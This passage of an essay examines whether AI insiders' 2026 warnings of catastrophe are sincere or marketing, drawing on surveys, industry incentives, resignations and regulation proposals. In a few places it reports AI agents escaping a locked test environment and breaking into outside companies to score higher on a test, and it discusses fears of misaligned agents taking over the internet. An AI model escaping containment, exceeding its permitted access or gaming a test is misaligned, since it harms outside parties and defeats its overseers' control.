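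Some studies have examined insiders' values. Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, considered scientists' values alongside their views on AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about religion and about AI systems that might have experiences of their own. More religious researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage such systems, while religious members of the public were more likely to want governments to regulate or ban them. If religion can go with opposite opinions in the two groups, individualism might too, so results from the public are a poor guide to how AI researchers' values relate to their opinions.

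No published study appears to have given Kahan's scales to published AI researchers, AI safety specialists or lab staff and also asked them how likely an AI catastrophe is. It is therefore conjecture that individualists in AI labs fear for human autonomy, that the safety community is egalitarian in Douglas's sense, or that AI researchers have the values associated with calm about nuclear power. The short version of Kahan's scales has only 12 statements, so a survey such as ESPAI could easily include it.

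Such a survey still wouldn't show whether people bring their values to a job or acquire them there. Some cultural theorists think outlooks belong to institutions, and people adopt a new one when they move from a university to a trading floor. Kahan doubts this, and points out that a proper test would need to assign people to workplaces at random. If Kahan is right and values are fairly stable, values can't easily explain why Hinton and Bengio, after decades in the field, became alarmed in the same year.

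## Does alarm serve the AI industry?

The explanations so far apply only if alarmed insiders mean what they say. Some critics doubt that they do and call the warnings "hype". AI companies do have unusual reasons to talk about danger, and some of the most alarming statements by lab staff came in September 2026, weeks before Anthropic was expected to go public.

### Four claims in one word

People who call the warnings hype may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

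One argument is that warnings advertise the product. If a company's AI could end the world, it must be powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. Quartz wrote that an essay on AI's dangers by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also read as "a positioning statement". When Michael Froman interviewed Amodei for the Council on Foreign Relations, he said a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing".

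Another is that companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls this "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies may want regulation to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

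Researchers who study AI's present harms, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from what AI is already doing. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) comes close to this claim. It cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

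Karpf also makes the mildest claim, that companies exploit sincere warnings. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions".

None of these claims strictly requires anyone to lie, though people who talk about marketing stunts usually mean that someone is lying.

### Industry scientists were usually the calm ones

In older industries, scientists with a commercial interest tended to be reassuring. Neil and colleagues found that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than toxicologists in universities and government did. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of the British Toxicology Society, also found that industry toxicologists had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than academic toxicologists did.

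The pattern was similar for nuclear waste. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than business consultants and scientists in private laboratories or federal organisations did. Biologists were the most worried, but the pattern held whatever the respondents' field, so a higher share of biologists at universities can't explain it.

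The federal scientists had no product to sell, but their employer had an interest other than profit. The federal government was responsible for disposing of the waste, while states and towns might have to live near it.

We can't tell from these surveys whether employers changed their scientists' minds or hired scientists who were already calm. Neil and colleagues thought the bias arose from weak evidence, since toxicologists disagreed about whether animal tests, their main method, could predict harm to people. An employer's interest has less influence when a measurement would settle the dispute. The evidence about an AI catastrophe is weaker still, so we should expect interests to matter at least as much.

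For published AI researchers, however, the effect seems small. ESPAI's median was the same in industry as in academia, and in Field's survey industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, the same pattern as in the older industries. If alarm were profitable and financial interest shaped opinion, industry researchers should have been more worried than academics. Neither survey is strong evidence about frontier labs, though, because most industry researchers work elsewhere.

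### Why a warning might pay in AI

With AI, the ability that makes a product dangerous is often the one that makes it valuable. A bank can use a model that finds security flaws to protect itself, and a thief can use the same model to rob the bank. By contrast, a pesticide isn't more useful to farmers because it might poison them, and a reactor doesn't produce more electricity because it might melt down.

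A company can warn people about AI and show how good its own AI is in the same announcement, as Anthropic did on 30 November 2026. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

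The imagined harm also lies in the future. A chemical company that admits its plant leaks may lose customers this year, but a customer who hears that some later AI might cause extinction has no obvious reason to cancel a subscription to a current one.

A reputation for caution is also useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become more interested in the same practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei presents this as a way to make the whole industry safer, but it also means Anthropic gains staff, and sometimes business, by being known for taking danger seriously.

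Alarm can also seriously harm a company. A government that believes AI could kill everyone may restrict or ban it, and talented people may refuse to build it. So we can't tell from incentives alone whether a lab should want its staff to sound frightened. The answer may depend on whether the lab is known for safety and whether the warning is about AI in general or about the lab itself.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

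The September warnings began with Jacob Coxon, 27, who had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. When he announced his resignation on X, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He argued that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible lab (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*).

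Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. He had heard many executives and senior researchers express fear, and he thought that, if anything, they toned down their language for the press.

Less than 90 minutes later, Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

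Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts from other insiders. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that the sentiment was common among colleagues. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no figure for literal extinction but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic promised that the fear wasn't clever marketing, and offered to give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival.

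Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board the same week. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

*I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation announcement from OpenAI had received. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

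Axios reported that many people immediately saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations blunder or a "calculated dose of fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

The posts would have been odd advertising. Coxon accused Anthropic of irresponsibility, and Hubinger, who was in charge of solving the problem, then told millions of people that the company didn't know how to solve it. A company that wanted to seem powerful and trustworthy would be unlikely to choose those words. Hubinger also replied so quickly that there was little time to plan a campaign. Outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic had discussed what staff might say in such a case, or that it was glad to look candid afterwards, but no evidence of a plan has come out.

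### "Pacing the Frontier"

Before Coxon resigned, lab staff had asked for a way to slow down. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

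A week later, staff at the labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employed by companies that build frontier models. The number soon passed 1,300. According to SmarterX, the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

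The signatories wanted the means to slow AI down if it ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's endorsement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future". People could sign this whether they put the risk of extinction at 20% or 0.1%.

Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down now because AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and because the July break-in had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every lab, coordinating labs in democratic countries, and then trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.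 Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk called Amodei "right".

On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen found that by early December it had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. On 30 November the heads of several labs called for limits again. Amodei outlined a law that would require independent audits, let the government block training or releases, and make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, and wanted labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

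### Sacks and the cost of rules

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks first told the labs to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he thought product liability should discipline AI companies rather than a system of official approval. Two days after Amodei's first essay, he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He called the November plan obvious regulatory capture, because large labs could absorb its fixed costs and makers of small custom models could not.

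The economic argument is sound. A safety programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. Whether Amodei's plan would put smaller companies at this disadvantage depends on which companies it covers.

Sacks made the point in October about a draft bill that Anthropic had written. The bill treated a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his view that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that it would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does catch more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will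 cost $10 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. Congress could prevent this by raising the threshold over time, so the objection is more to how the bill is drafted than to regulating frontier labs.

Amodei's speed limits would restrict the leading labs most, since a start-up that adapts another company's model has no next frontier model to delay. But a leading lab can gain from a limit that applies to everyone, because it keeps its lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already has the kinds of testing and auditing that Amodei wants the government to impose on others.

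Musk and Altman, who compete with Anthropic, supported Amodei's September proposal. Their support counts against the idea that the proposal was designed to benefit Anthropic alone, but not against the idea that it would benefit the large labs together at the expense of small ones. Some employees of smaller, venture-funded labs also signed the July statement, but it contained no rules that could have burdened their employers.

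Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic did not sign a letter that summer in support of open AI development. The company said it had never advocated banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but it wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. A crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from careless people, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators.

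Sacks's alternative has its own problems. A lab that slows down alone may be overtaken by a rival, and labs that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Liability could deter ordinary accidents, but nobody would be alive to sue after human extinction. A company can therefore have an honest reason to ask for rules instead of stopping.

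Karpf also worries that companies would come to control the outside evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to accept them. He argues that an evaluator who is based at Anthropic and earns a fifth of what its staff earn will eventually apply for a job there. Amodei's November outline answers part of this worry because it would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement, but evaluators would still be tempted by the higher salary.

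### Alarm before there was money in it

The alarm came before there was something to sell, which suggests that commercial interest didn't create it. OpenAI's founders discussed the danger in private emails in 2015. Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. In that year's ESPAI, long before ChatGPT, the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%.

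This is strong evidence that the concern is older than the business, but weaker evidence about anyone's motives now. The 2016 paper was about accidents in machine-learning systems in general, and a person could take those seriously without expecting extinction. Someone who was sincere ten years ago can also learn to use the subject to their advantage, and may time an essay with investors in mind.

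### Academics and former employees

Many of the people who worry about catastrophe don't work for a lab. Geoffrey Hinton, who has left Google, told the BBC the day after Coxon's resignation that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. Yoshua Bengio spent his career at a university. Most academics who answered ESPAI had no lab to promote, yet half of them put the risk at 5% or more.

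Academics can have other interests, since alarming research attracts grants and attention, and some academics advise companies or own shares. Attention would give a famous scientist a reason to speak in public, but it can't explain how thousands of researchers answered an anonymous survey.

### Staff who gave up pay

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when faking it would cost the speaker money. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills contrasted him with researchers who had resigned from other labs after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

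He did keep equity in OpenAI, so he could still profit if frightening talk about AI raises the value of every lab, though he had just accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and encouraged governments to restrain it. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months, and his sudden fame may be worth something. It would still be an odd way to make money, because he could have earned more by staying two months longer before posting the thread.

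Thomas's offer to give up his equity is much weaker evidence, since he can't actually trade it for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do it once Anthropic's shares were on sale. Hubinger and Wang also kept their jobs, and their pay and shares still depend on a company whose technology they call deadly. That doesn't make them insincere, since someone who works on alignment may think leaving would make things worse.

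Companies can make sacrifices too. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and delayed pretraining its next one by six weeks. Six weeks is a long delay for a company in a close race. But Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering.

### The backlash

If the warnings were meant as marketing, they were poorly received in Washington. Trump refused to slow down because China might catch up, and *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said it was up to the companies to make AI safe. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. By late October, lawmakers saw the current AI leaders as "a monumental political liability", according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Polls that autumn found that most Americans wanted slower AI development.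 TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that China's government called the labs' warnings "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook.

A campaign can fail, so a bad result doesn't prove that nobody planned a campaign. The damage may also have been uneven across labs. A politician who comes to dislike the whole industry may still prefer the lab that admits the danger, and so may customers.

The backlash is more relevant to the claim that attention to extinction distracts from present harms. Americans were already unhappy about AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills before September, and Axios thought this was the bigger political risk for the industry. In the week after Coxon's resignation, while commentators argued about whether humanity would survive the decade, the House leadership scheduled a vote on who should pay for the electricity infrastructure that AI needs. The debate about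 extinction didn't push electricity costs off the agenda. One vote is weak evidence, though, and newspapers with limited space may still have dropped stories about biased software or workers' rights to make room for coverage of Coxon.

### A motive to speak and the truth of what is said

If someone benefits from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Smoke-alarm makers profit from fear of fire, and fire is a real danger. The same applies to reassuring claims. Industry toxicologists had a motive to think chemicals were safe, but many chemicals are in fact safe.

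A speaker's self-interest matters most when we have only their word for a claim. If a lab would issue the same warning whether or not it believed in the danger, the warning is not evidence of either danger or safety, and we should use the estimate that the other evidence supports. Hubinger's 10% is a judgment that outsiders can't verify, so his position at Anthropic is a fair reason to give it less weight. The July break-in is different because it happened to companies outside OpenAI, and they could have contradicted OpenAI's account. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can attack systems nobody told them to attack, whatever OpenAI gains or loses by reporting it. It falls far short of showing that AI could cause extinction.

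Sincerity doesn't make a warning true either. Coxon could have given up any amount of money for a mistaken belief.

The claim that companies exploit sincere warnings holds up best under these tests, because Amodei himself describes how a reputation for responsibility attracts recruits. But he has also played down alarm. In January, Amodei (2026) told readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to avoid "doomerism" and complained of sensational voices, which is consistent with Coxon's remark that executives speak more mildly in public than in private. The charge of regulatory capture is plausible for particular provisions, such as a fixed computing threshold, but nobody has shown that the labs invented or exaggerated the danger to obtain them. Warnings can work as advertising, but that is a poor explanation for why staff give them, especially staff who accuse their own employer.

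Commercial interest could easily affect which warnings reach the public, when they appear and which laws the companies propose alongside them, but it can't explain why academics with nothing to sell estimated in 2016 that the chance of disaster was 5%.
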